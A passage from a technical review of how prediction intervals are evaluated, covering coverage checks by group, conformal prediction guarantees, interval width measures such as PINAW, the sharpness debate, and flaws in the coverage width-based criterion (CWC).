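However, an evaluator who groups cases by outcome should not expect 90% coverage in every group. The log-normal model in the simulation has the correct form, so its intervals are close to the best possible, yet they cover only 82% of the largest outcomes. A correct central 90% interval leaves 5% of outcomes above its upper bound, and most of these are large. If all of them fell in the largest quarter of outcomes, they would make up a fifth of it, and coverage there would be 80%. The 64% coverage of standard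 conformal prediction is still a fault, but the shortfall should be measured from about 82% rather than 90%.

The same reasoning applies to the conflict data. Only about 13% of the outcomes are non-zero, and any outcome above an upper bound must be one of them. If 5% of all outcomes lay above the bound, as a correct interval allows, coverage of the non-zero values could be at most 62%. Much of the gap between 52% and 90% could therefore arise even with correct intervals.

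Lerch and colleagues call the general problem the forecaster's dilemma. In their example, the observation is normal with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/3. A perfect forecaster knows μ and forecasts the true distribution, while an "extremist" forecasts the same distribution shifted up by 2.5. The mean absolute error over all cases is 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of observations, it is 1.35 for the perfect forecaster and 1.16 for the extremist, so the extremist appears better.

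Coverage can mislead in the same way. In this example, the extremist's 90% intervals contain only 8% of all outcomes. But when the outcome is 2, they contain it 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the perfect forecaster.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead. Among all cases with the same forecast, a correct 90% interval contains 90% of outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) similarly recommends grouping cases with similar predictions and averaging their outcomes. Grouping by site or season is also safe if the forecaster knew the site and season and could take them into account.

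When observations are grouped by information that the forecaster lacked, variation in coverage indicates how much the forecaster could have gained from that information. It does not mean that the forecaster misused the information that was available. For example, the climatological forecaster does not know μ, and its intervals cover 98% of observations when μ is 0 but 63% when μ is 2.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

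Conformal prediction can make average coverage correct for almost any model. In the split version, the forecaster withholds n cases from training, calculates the model's absolute error on each, and uses one of the larger errors as the margin on both sides of every new prediction. For 90% intervals with n = 99, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The error on a new case is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin.

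This argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, so the new case could just as well have been one of those withheld. The argument holds even if the model is wrong or the errors are not normally distributed, but a gradual change in the climate or a new measuring instrument would violate exchangeability.

Conformal prediction intervals built from n withheld cases have coverage of at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that these limits apply to coverage and not to width. A model that fits badly has large errors and therefore produces wide intervals, but its coverage guarantee is the same as a good model's. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of withheld cases. With n = 99 and α =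 0.1, the true coverage for one particular set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

The guarantee is also an average over new cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a 95% interval for the effect of a drug on blood pressure. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% coverage overall, if there are few enough of these patients that higher coverage among older patients makes up the difference.

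Patients would prefer a guarantee of 95% coverage for people with exactly their characteristics. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that when characteristics vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data, because the intervals would need infinite expected length. No past patient matches the new one exactly, so without an assumption that similar patients respond similarly, past data can't support a definite conclusion about the new case.

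Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet the weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to issue 99.5% intervals to everyone. Only 0.5% of all cases are then misses, so even if they all fell in one group containing 10% of the population, that group's miss rate would be 5%. In general, if each group makes up at least a share δ of the population, the crude method replaces the miss rate α with αδ. With normal errors, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can produce intervals that are substantially narrower on average than those of the crude method.

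These results concern guarantees that hold without assumptions about the distribution. He and Yang assume that the distribution of errors changes smoothly with the inputs, and prove that coverage for given inputs then approaches the nominal level as the data increase. A forecaster can avoid such assumptions and still get guarantees for a limited number of groups named in advance. With ten sites, for example, the forecaster can apply split conformal prediction to each site separately. The forecaster must then withhold cases from every site, and a site with fewer than nine withheld cases gets an infinite 90% interval.

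Separate calibration does not work directly for overlapping groups, such as coastal sites and winter months. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method that does. For K groups chosen in advance, it guarantees that coverage in a group G lies between

1 − α and 1 − α + K / ((n + 1) P(G))

where P(G) is the share of all cases that belong to the group. With 20 groups and n = 1,000, coverage in a group containing half the cases can exceed the nominal level by at most 4 percentage points. For a group with 2% of the cases the formula gives 100 points, which is no limit at all, so the intervals there could be far too wide. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly 1 − α in every group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends group guarantees to groups defined by inputs and outcomes together. In all these methods, coverage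 within a group is still an average, and a site with correct coverage over the year may have too little in winter.

### What a coverage check is good for

PICP is easy to understand, which Schmidinger and Heuvelink count as a clear advantage. Anyone with the published intervals and the outcomes can also check it independently, without access to the model or the full predictive distributions.

A PICP far below the nominal coverage can be enough to reject a forecast, even though a PICP close to it proves little. He and Yang tested eleven methods on the wind farm, all with a nominal coverage of 90%. Nine covered between 89% and 93% of outcomes, and choosing among them requires the closer checks described above. The other two covered 74.6% and 13.7%, which is clearly inadequate even without a breakdown by region. The method with 13.7% coverage also had by far the narrowest intervals, averaging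 4 megawatt-hours compared with 41 to 74 for the others, so an evaluator who looked only at width would have ranked it first.

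## Measuring interval width and its trade-off with coverage

The width of a prediction interval is u − l, in the same units as the outcome. Evaluators usually report the mean width over the n test cases, (1/n) Σ (u_i − l_i), or the median width.

The mean and median widths can differ a lot. If 90 intervals are 2 units wide and ten are 22 units wide, the mean is 4 and the median is 2. The mean suits a user whose costs rise in proportion to width, because it counts the ten wide intervals at their full size. But one infinitely wide interval, which conformal prediction can produce when there are too few past errors, makes the mean infinite and barely changes the median. *conformalForecast* (2026), which presents a software package for time series, tracks the median width of the latest 100 intervals at each forecast horizon.

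### Dividing width by the range of the target

The prediction interval normalized average width (PINAW) is the mean width divided by the range of the observed outcomes:

PINAW = mean width / (y_max − y_min)

Average interval width divided by the range of the observations has no units, so it can be compared across forecasts of different quantities, such as wind speed and river flow. It can exceed 1, because intervals can be wider than the range of observations in a short test period with little variation, although Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri (2024), in *Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation*, write that the division keeps the measure between 0 and 1.

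A more serious weakness is that the range depends on only two observations. Suppose 1,000 daily river flows run from 5 to 105 cubic metres per second, and the intervals have a mean width of 20. If a flood of 405 replaces one ordinary day and the intervals stay the same, PINAW falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

| Mean width divided by | Without the flood | With the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Range (100, then 400) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
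| Standard deviation (20, then 23) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Distance from the 5% to the 95% quantile (60) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri use the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles in their own method for this reason.

The range also tends to grow with the number of observations. For independent normal outcomes, its expected value is about 5.0 standard deviations in a sample of 100 and 7.7 in a sample of 10,000. If two sites have identical intervals and climates, the one with 10,000 observations will have a PINAW about 35% lower than the one with 100. This is a problem only when comparing sites or periods, because within one test set every method's average width is divided by the same range, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

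### Scaling for sites of different size

Some scaling is necessary when sites differ in size. An interval of 20 megawatts is 10% of the capacity of a 200-megawatt plant, while an interval of 2 megawatts is 20% of the capacity of a 10-megawatt plant. An unscaled average over the two depends almost entirely on the larger plant. There are several alternatives to the range:

- The standard deviation of the outcomes at each site is less sensitive to extremes. It also gives a rough benchmark, because a 90% interval from a normal long-run distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide.
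- Installed capacity suits power plants. Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2026), in *CoCopula*, divide solar output by the maximum capacity of the site or power system. This divisor is known in advance and does not depend on the test outcomes, but soil pH and temperature have no equivalent.
- The width of a climatological interval, which comes from the site's historical record, shows how much the forecast improves on that record. In the four-forecaster simulation, the ideal forecaster's ratio is 3.29/4.65, or 0.71. The climatology should be specific to the season and hour, since otherwise a solar forecast could score well merely by distinguishing day from night.

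A low scaled width can still mean that a site is easy to forecast. Comparing forecasters at the same site avoids that ambiguity.

### Wind speed at Stateline

Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting hourly average wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border between Oregon and Washington. They used 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003.

The persistence method takes the latest wind speed as its central forecast and uses its 19 most recent forecast errors to represent the uncertainty. The autoregressive method fits a daily cycle and a linear dependence on recent wind speeds at the site, and gives its forecast as a normal distribution. The regime-switching space–time method (RST) also uses measurements from two other towers, at Goodnoe Hills and Kennewick, and fits a separate model for each atmospheric regime.

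| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Mean width (m/s) | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 2.63 | 89.2% | 7.51 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 2.74 | 90.4% | 6.55 |
| RST | 51.2% | 2.20 | 88.4% | 5.31 |

Coverage of the 90% intervals differs by only 2 percentage points, but the RST intervals are 19% narrower than the autoregressive ones and 29% narrower than those from persistence. RST also has the best continuous ranked probability score, a measure of the whole predictive distribution, followed by autoregression and then persistence. RST scored better than autoregression in each of the seven months.

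Mean width does not show how widths vary from hour to hour, so Gneiting and colleagues also drew box plots, which they call sharpness diagrams. For each method, a box runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the widths, with a line at the median, and whiskers extend to the 5th and 95th percentiles. A low box means most intervals are narrow, and a long upper whisker means some are much wider. Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri point out that the widest intervals matter to a grid operator who plans reserve power for the worst case.

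At Stateline, widths varied most for persistence, then for RST, and least for autoregression. Variation is desirable if intervals widen when the wind is harder to predict. The autoregressive widths changed only as the training period moved forward, so they could not respond to rapid changes in predictability. Each persistence interval was based on 19 errors, so its width would vary by chance even when predictability was constant.

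The same caution applies to the coefficient of variation of the widths, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a simple measure of how well intervals adapt. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, the highest coefficient, 0.39, came from a method whose widths followed the model's sensitivity instead of the noise in the data. Quantile regression had a coefficient of 0.31 and produced the tightest intervals.

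### Two meanings of "trade-off"

For a single forecaster with a given predictive distribution, more coverage always requires more width. If the errors are normal, the central intervals have these widths:

| Coverage | Width in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.56 |
| 90% | 3.29 |
| 95% | 3.92 |
| 99% | 5.15 |

Each additional percentage point of coverage requires a larger increase in width than the last. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval that extends z standard deviations on either side of the forecast has coverage 2Φ(z) − 1 and width 2σz, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Width therefore rises with coverage at a rate of σ/φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density. This rate is about 0.06σ per percentage point at 80% coverage, 0.10σ at 90% and 0.69σ at 99%.

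Intervals with adequate coverage can be too wide to be useful. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) predicted the results of repeated psychology experiments. One method of constructing intervals achieved at least nominal coverage with models that corrected for selective publication, but in one project the intervals were so wide that they conveyed little information.

One forecaster can, however, issue narrower intervals than another without lower coverage, by having better information or making better use of the same information. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, adds a "noisily informed" forecaster to the simulation with the ideal and climatological forecasters. This forecaster sees μ, the current state of the atmosphere, with a measurement error (of variance 1/2 in one of Pohle's illustrations) but treats the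 reading as exact, so its intervals have low coverage. The forecaster could correct this in two ways.

| 90% intervals | True coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Knows μ exactly | 90% | 3.29 |
| Noisy reading, treated as exact | 82% | 3.29 |
| Noisy reading, intervals simply widened | 90% | 4.03 |
| Noisy reading, forecast recalibrated | 90% | 3.80 |
| Ignores μ | 90% | 4.65 |

Recalibration moves the centre of the forecast a third of the way from the reading back to the long-run mean, because an extreme reading is probably due in part to measurement error. This makes the forecast errors smaller, so the intervals can reach 90% coverage with less width than if the forecaster only widened them. A more accurate instrument would narrow the intervals further.

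Both meanings can apply to the same real data. Moradi and colleagues recalibrated 90% intervals for the total solar output of three US power systems, giving more weight to past errors from similar hours. Widths here are percentages of installed capacity.

| Power system | Original coverage | Original width | Recalibrated coverage | Recalibrated width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midcontinent | 80.9% | 12.5% | 94.9% | 11.5% |
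| Southwest Power Pool | 80.9% | 13.6% | 95.5% | 13.7% |
| Texas | 75.0% | 18.5% | 92.1% | 23.2% |

In the Midcontinent system, coverage rose by 14 points while the intervals became 8% narrower, probably because the original intervals were too wide in some hours and too narrow in others. In Texas, coverage also rose, but the intervals became 25% wider.

### How a low average width can hide poor coverage

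A forecaster who wants the lowest average width for a given average coverage has an incentive to cover hard cases less often than easy ones. Suppose two sites have the same number of observations and normal errors, with standard deviation 1 at the easy site and 3 at the hard one. Intervals with 90% coverage at each site are 3.29 wide at the easy site and 9.87 wide at the hard one, a total of 13.16.

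At these widths, one more point of coverage costs about 0.10 at the easy site and 0.29 at the hard one. The forecaster can therefore reduce the total by adding coverage at the easy site and giving up the same amount at the hard site. This stops paying when the marginal costs are equal:

1/φ(z₁) = 3/φ(z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the half-widths at the easy and hard sites, each in units of that site's standard deviation. Because φ(z) is proportional to exp(−z²/2), the condition becomes

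z₁² − z₂² = 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.197

Average coverage of 90% also requires Φ(z₁) + Φ(z₂) = 1.9. The solution is z₁ ≈ 2.045 and z₂ ≈ 1.408, which gives widths of 4.09 and 8.45. Coverage is 95.9% at the easy site and 84.1% at the hard one.

| Intervals | Coverage at easy site | Coverage at hard site | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width at both sites | 99.99% | 80.0% | 15.4 |
| Honest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 13.2 |
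| Smallest total width | 95.9% | 84.1% | 12.5 |

An evaluator who compared only average coverage and average width would correctly prefer the honest intervals to the constant-width ones, but would also prefer the third set to the honest ones. At the hard site, the third set has a miss rate of 16%, compared with 10% for the honest intervals.

The distortion can be much larger with more sites. If nine sites have errors with standard deviation 1 and a tenth has errors with standard deviation 10, minimizing total width at 90% average coverage gives 97% coverage at each of the nine sites and only 27% at the tenth. The total width is 26% smaller than it would be with 90% coverage at every site.

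Dividing each site's width by its own error standard deviation would remove the incentive to cover easy sites more than hard ones, because raising coverage by one point from 90% would then add the same scaled width at every site. Penalising the widest intervals more heavily strengthens the incentive. Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri train neural networks to minimise the average width of the widest intervals plus λ times the average width of the rest, with a penalty if overall coverage is too low. In the two-site example, this weighting with λ = 0.5 and average coverage held at 90% would give 98% coverage at the easy site and 82% at the hard one. Their method reduced the largest widths while keeping overall coverage close to its target, but an evaluator should also check coverage in the most variable cases.

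### The debate over sharpness

Whether maximising sharpness subject to calibration prevents the trading between cases in the two-site example depends on what calibration means. Correct average coverage is clearly too weak a condition. Even probabilistic calibration, which requires correct coverage at every nominal level, permits the same kind of trading.

Gneiting and colleagues show this with a family of counterexamples. In one numerical version, the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in a hard case and 0.1 in an easy case. The forecaster issues an equal mixture of normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 0.5 in the hard case, and the same mixture shrunk by a factor of 5 in the easy case. Averaged over the two cases, every quantile has the correct coverage. The 90% intervals cover 81% of outcomes in the hard case and 99% in the easy one, but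 their total width is 3.14, compared with 3.62 for the ideal forecaster.

They did prove a limited version of the principle. If a forecaster always issues the same distribution and is probabilistically calibrated, the variance of that distribution is at least the average variance of the true distributions. For other forecasters, the result can depend on the measure of sharpness. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) calls the use of average variance "somewhat arbitrary", and *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) also has reservations about it. The counterexample shows that average variance and interval width can give opposite results. If the mixture for the hard case has standard deviations 1 and 0.2, and the forecaster shrinks it by a factor of 2 for the easy case, the forecasts still have a lower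 average variance than the true distributions. But their 90% intervals have a total width of 3.84, compared with 3.62 for the ideal forecaster.

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected to the principle, seeing no need for "a subsidiary criterion of sharpness". Gneiting and colleagues had motivated it with the four-forecaster simulation, in which every forecaster had a nearly flat PIT histogram. Mitchell and Wallis considered that simulation unrealistic for time series, where successive outcomes usually depend on one another, and gave an alternative example in which existing methods did distinguish the forecasts.

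In *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, a comment on their article, Tsyplakov (2011) took a position between the two. He proved the principle for a stronger condition, auto-calibration, which requires that the outcomes in all cases with the same forecast distribution follow that distribution. The proof uses proper scores, whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. If a forecast is auto-calibrated, its expected score depends only on the forecast distributions and therefore measures their sharpness. The ideal forecast has the best expected score of all forecasts based on the same information, so it is also the sharpest auto-calibrated one among them. Auto-calibration excludes the intervals that minimised total width in the two-site example, because the wide ones cover 84% of outcomes and the narrow ones 96%.

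Tsyplakov agreed that a separate sharpness criterion was somewhat excessive, because perfect auto-calibration may be unattainable in practice and a proper score already combines calibration with sharpness. But he disputed Mitchell and Wallis's reliance on tests that PIT values are uniform and independent. His counterexample, which he admits is artificial, is a series that looks like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, although a complicated function of each value closely predicts the next. Forecasting the standard normal distribution every time would pass ordinary PIT tests. Yet if the function leaves a variance of 0.01 unexplained, a forecaster who knows it can issue 90% intervals of width 0.33 instead of 3.29.

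Pohle extends the principle to forecasts that are not perfectly calibrated by splitting the expected score, with lower values better, into three parts:

expected score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that uses only the long-run distribution. Resolution is the improvement available from the information in the forecasts, and miscalibration is the loss from using that information badly. For the noisily informed forecaster, the expected squared error of the central forecast is 2 (uncertainty) − 0.67 (resolution) + 0.17 (miscalibration) = 1.50. Recalibration removes the 0.17, but only more information can increase the resolution. Width alone is not enough to distinguish these parts, since the noisily informed forecaster's intervals were as narrow as the ideal forecaster's before recalibration.

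The objections therefore apply more to sharpness as a separate criterion than to reporting width alongside PICP.

### Comparing widths when coverages differ

Two methods rarely have exactly the same coverage, so a method may have narrower intervals partly because it covers less. Schweizer and colleagues suggest first discarding methods with unacceptable coverage. With N test cases, their minimum is

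1 − α − 1.645 √(α(1 − α)/N)

which allows for chance variation. For 90% intervals it is 85.1% with 100 cases and 89.3% with 5,136. Applied to Stateline, the second threshold would exclude both persistence (89.2%) and RST (88.4%), leaving only the autoregressive method. With large samples, this rule can discard a much sharper method for a shortfall that few users would notice.

The evaluator can instead estimate how wide each method's intervals would be at nominal coverage. If the errors are roughly normal, the evaluator multiplies the mean width by the ratio of the z-value for nominal coverage to the z-value for observed coverage. For RST this ratio is 1.645/1.572, which raises the mean width from 5.31 to 5.56 metres per second. The same adjustment gives 6.47 for autoregression and 7.69 for persistence. RST's advantage over autoregression shrinks from 19% to 14%, so its lower coverage explains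 only part of the difference.

Adjusting the 50% intervals to their nominal coverage reverses the ranking of persistence and autoregression by width. Before adjustment, the persistence intervals were slightly narrower, at 2.63 against 2.74, but the autoregressive intervals covered 55.6% of outcomes. At 50% coverage, the widths are about 2.58 for persistence and 2.41 for autoregression.

Recalibrating each method on separate data before the test avoids the assumption of normal errors. *Skew-adaptive conformal prediction* (2026) compared two methods this way at 90% nominal coverage and reported the ratio of their average widths, which was below 1 on all seven data sets. The calibration step must be able to narrow intervals as well as widen them. In *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target* (2026), it could only widen them, so a method whose intervals started too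 wide could not be corrected. Recalibration also means comparing what the methods could achieve after correction instead of the intervals they actually issued.

If forecasts are available at several nominal levels, the evaluator can plot mean width against observed coverage and compare methods at the same coverage. Moradi and colleagues did this for levels from 50% to 95%. In the Texas system, one recalibration method used the same correction for every hour, and its 90% intervals covered 87.6% of outcomes with a mean width of 21.7% of capacity. A second method gave more weight to similar hours, and its 90% intervals covered 92.1% with a width of 23.2%, so neither method was better on both measures. The second method's 80% intervals covered 80.8% with a width of 16.8%. Interpolating between its two results gives a width of about 20.6% at 87.6% coverage, roughly 5% narrower than the first method's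 intervals.

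## Coverage-width criteria and how they can be gamed

When two sets of intervals are compared, usually neither has both better coverage and less width, so the evaluator must decide how much extra width a gain in coverage justifies. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, observes that statistics has many rules of thumb but none for how much wider an interval may reasonably be in return for 1% less undercoverage. Owen writes about confidence intervals, but users of prediction intervals face the same problem. Yin, Fallah-Shorshani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantile Extreme Gradient Boosting for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared models that differed in both coverage and width, and ranked them by a single number, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC).

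### Training a network to output two bounds

Training a model also requires a single number to minimise. A neural network normally learns from examples of the right answer, but a data set contains outcomes, not correct bounds. In *Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method for Construction of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals*, Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011) instead trained a network with two outputs, one for each bound, to minimise a criterion that combined interval width with coverage. The method assumes no particular shape for the distribution. On ten benchmark problems, they found it simpler, faster and more reliable than three older techniques.

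The coverage part makes such a criterion hard to minimise. A tiny change to the network usually moves no bound past an outcome, so PICP stays the same, but when a bound does pass one, PICP jumps. Standard training methods follow the slope of the criterion, which here carries no information about coverage. Khosravi and colleagues instead used simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a poor solution. Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri object that such searches do not guarantee even a local minimum. *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that training on the available criteria does not always converge, and that some networks that converge still give suboptimal intervals. A 2018 method replaced the count of covered outcomes with a smooth approximation, which lets standard training methods work.

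### The formula and its threshold

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, write the criterion in a form equivalent to

CWC = mean width × (1 + 1{PICP < 1 − α} × exp(η × (1 − α − PICP)))

Lower CWC values are better. Many users replace the mean width with PINAW. If coverage reaches the nominal level, the indicator is 0 and CWC equals the mean width. If coverage falls short, the exponential term applies, and the constant η sets how fast it grows with the shortfall. Khosravi and colleagues proposed η = 50, and most later users have kept it.

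Suppose 90% intervals for wind power have a mean width of 20 megawatts over 1,000 test cases. If 901 observations fall inside their intervals, CWC is 20. If only 899 do, coverage is 0.001 too low and CWC rises to 20 × (1 + exp(0.05)) ≈ 41. The score roughly doubles as soon as coverage drops just below 90%, whatever the value of η, because the exponential term starts at exp(0) = 1.

| PICP of 90% intervals | Multiplier on width, η = 50 | Multiplier on width, η = 10 |
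|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |
| 89.9% | 2.05 | 2.01 |
| 89% | 2.65 | 2.11 |
| 85% | 13.2 | 2.65 |
| 80% | 149 | 3.72 |

With η = 50, a forecaster at 89% coverage could make the intervals 2.6 times as wide to reach 90% and still improve the CWC score. If the errors are normal, reaching 90% requires only 3% more width, so the trade-off built into CWC does not reflect how much width the extra coverage actually requires.

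The wind forecasts at Stateline show the effect on a real comparison.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width (m/s) | CWC, η = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89.2% | 7.51 | 18.7 |
| Autoregressive | 90.4% | 6.55 | 6.55 |
| RST | 88.4% | 5.31 | 17.1 |

The autoregressive method scores far better than the other two on CWC, although RST had the best continuous ranked probability score. For the 50% intervals, all three methods exceeded the nominal coverage, so CWC equals the mean width and ranks RST first and the autoregressive method last.

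The threshold can also penalise correct forecasts by chance. In a test set of 100 independent cases, correct 90% intervals have a 42% chance of a PICP below 90%. If the outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1, these intervals are 3.29 wide, but their CWC averages 14.2 over many test sets. A forecaster who issued 95% intervals and labelled them 90% would average 4.0. The criterion rewards forecasters for overstating their uncertainty. A larger test set reduces this effect but does not remove it, because correct intervals still cover less than 90% of cases about half the time, and the multiplier is then at least 2.

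### Pinson and Tastu's counterexample

Pinson and Tastu showed that CWC can rank worse intervals above better ones even when chance plays no part and PICP equals the nominal coverage exactly. They were commenting on two papers by Khosravi and co-authors that used CWC to compare wind power forecasts. They objected that CWC is not proper, meaning that a perfect forecast does not always get the best expected score.

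In their example, every outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution on the range 0 to 1, with density

g(x) = 12(x − 1/2)²

The density is zero in the middle and highest at the two ends. The corresponding cumulative distribution function is

G(x) = 4(x − 1/2)³ + 1/2

Setting G(x) to 0.05 and 0.95 gives the ideal central 90% interval, from 0.017 to 0.983. When the interval's PICP is exactly 90%, its CWC equals its width, 0.966.

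Suppose a forecaster draws a random number before each case. Nine times in ten, the forecaster issues the whole range from 0 to 1, which always contains the outcome, and otherwise issues the single point 0.5, which never does. Coverage is again 90%, but the average width is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. These intervals therefore score better on CWC than the ideal ones, although they contain no information. The interval score, which adds to the width a penalty for the distance of each miss, averages 0.98 for the ideal intervals and 1.65 for the random ones.

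Forbidding zero-width intervals would not help, because the forecaster could replace the point with the interval from 0.49 to 0.51, which would raise the average width only to 0.902. Calculating coverage separately for wide and narrow intervals exposes the trick, since the wide ones cover 100% of outcomes and the points cover none.

This version of the trick needs the odd density. If all outcomes came from the same normal distribution, mixing full and empty intervals would not improve the score, because width nearest the peak adds the most coverage. But real cases differ in difficulty, which lets a forecaster game the criterion even when errors are normal. In the earlier example of an easy site and a hard one, the intervals with the smallest total width had the same average coverage as the honest ones, so they get a better CWC.

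A network trained on CWC can arrive at the same result even if the forecaster is honest, because training keeps whatever changes lower the criterion. Pinson and Tastu did not show that this had happened in the wind-power papers, but they concluded that the quality of those results is hard to judge from CWC values alone.

### The paradox of Casella, Hwang and Robert

Statisticians had met a similar problem two decades earlier. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, examined losses that combine an interval's size with whether it covers the target. The simplest is the interval's length minus a fixed reward k if it covers the target. For confidence intervals for the mean of a normal distribution with unknown variance, they found that minimising the expected loss could produce very poor intervals. Owen retells a version due to James Berger,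 in which the usual Student's t interval has a higher expected loss than a rule that cuts the interval to zero length whenever the sample standard deviation is large.

The reason is easier to see with a prediction interval for a normal outcome with known standard deviation σ. An interval that extends h on either side of the mean has expected loss 2h − k(2Φ(h/σ) − 1). Choosing k = 9.70 makes the 90% interval the best choice when σ = 1. The same k then gives these results for other values of σ:

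| σ | Width with the lowest expected loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.02 | 96% |
| 1 | 3.29 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.59 | 75% |
| 3 | 4.28 | 52% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

A hit earns the same reward in every case but requires a wider interval when σ is larger. When σ exceeds 3.87, the width penalty for even a very narrow interval is larger than the expected reward for its coverage. The best-scoring interval is then a single point, which gives the user no indication of uncertainty in the cases where it is greatest. CWC applies its penalty to overall coverage instead of to each case, but it also counts all hits equally, so it too rewards giving up coverage in hard cases.

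Casella and colleagues showed that replacing length with a suitable nonlinear function of length can remove the paradox. Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, found a simpler remedy. He divides the length by σ, and the usual confidence interval then has the lowest expected loss. But Kabaila advises against using such losses more widely, because expected length and coverage are very different criteria. He would instead minimise a weighted average of expected length while keeping coverage at or above the stated level. Owen adds that choosing k means choosing a coverage level, which may differ from the interval's stated level.

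### The reply and later variants

Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in the same journal issue, in *Closure to the Discussion of Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation*. They analysed how CWC had affected the intervals in the two wind-power papers and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate intervals. According to *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*, they proposed a version of CWC that adds the coverage penalty to the width instead of multiplying the two.

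The additive version fixes a fault in the original formula, which gives intervals of zero width a CWC of 0, the best possible value, even if they never contain an outcome. With addition, these intervals get the full penalty for missing every outcome. However, the random intervals in Pinson and Tastu's example have the same overall coverage as the ideal ones, so they incur the same penalty and still score better because their average width is smaller. They would also score better under any other criterion that uses only overall coverage and average width and rewards smaller width at equal coverage.

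Addition can also give width too little influence. Suppose two methods both cover 89% of outcomes and have PINAWs of 0.1 and 0.4. If the penalty is the same exponential with η = 50, it adds 1.65 to each, giving scores of 1.75 and 2.05. The second method's intervals are four times as wide, but its score is only 17% higher. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019) argues that width can have too little effect on the criterion for this reason, and changes an addition in the formula back to a multiplication.

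Other researchers minimised width subject to a fixed coverage requirement, but Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri say this made intervals wider than necessary. A 2015 criterion they describe penalises the distance between the interval and the outcomes it misses, which neither PICP nor average width measures.

Theory also limits what a better formula could achieve. Owen cites a 2014 proof by Frongillo and Kash that the shortest 90% interval is not elicitable, meaning that no score is guaranteed to have its best expected value only when the forecaster reports that interval. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) notes an exception for intervals with an endpoint fixed by a quantile. This includes central intervals, whose endpoints are both quantiles.

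CWC remains in use despite these objections. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses it as the primary measure for comparing intervals. Schweizer and colleagues mention CWC but think the interval score better matches what they want from an interval.

### The same name for a different formula

*Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) uses the name CWC for a modified criterion:

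CWC = (1 − PINAW) × exp(−η × (PICP − (1 − α))²)

Higher scores are better here, and coverage above the nominal level lowers the score as much as coverage below it. MAPIE's documentation gives almost the same formula but cites the 2011 review by Khosravi and colleagues, which used the original formula. The table compares the two formulas for 90% intervals with a PINAW of 0.2 and η = 50.

| PICP | Original CWC (lower is better) | Modified CWC (higher is better) |
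|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29.9 | 0.49 |
| 85% | 2.64 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Anyone who read the modified values as if lower were better would choose the intervals with 80% coverage. The modified formula has no jump at the threshold, but it still has the flaw that Pinson and Tastu found. In their example, the ideal intervals score 0.03 and the random ones 0.10.

MAPIE's documentation gives the formula with the mean width in the units of the outcome. Applied literally, the formula can give a better score to intervals with worse coverage. If the mean width is 20 megawatts, the first factor is −19. With η = 50, the score is then −19 at 90% coverage and −2.6 at 70%. Dividing the mean width by the range of the outcomes avoids this unless the result, the PINAW, exceeds 1.

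### A benchmark that favoured CWC

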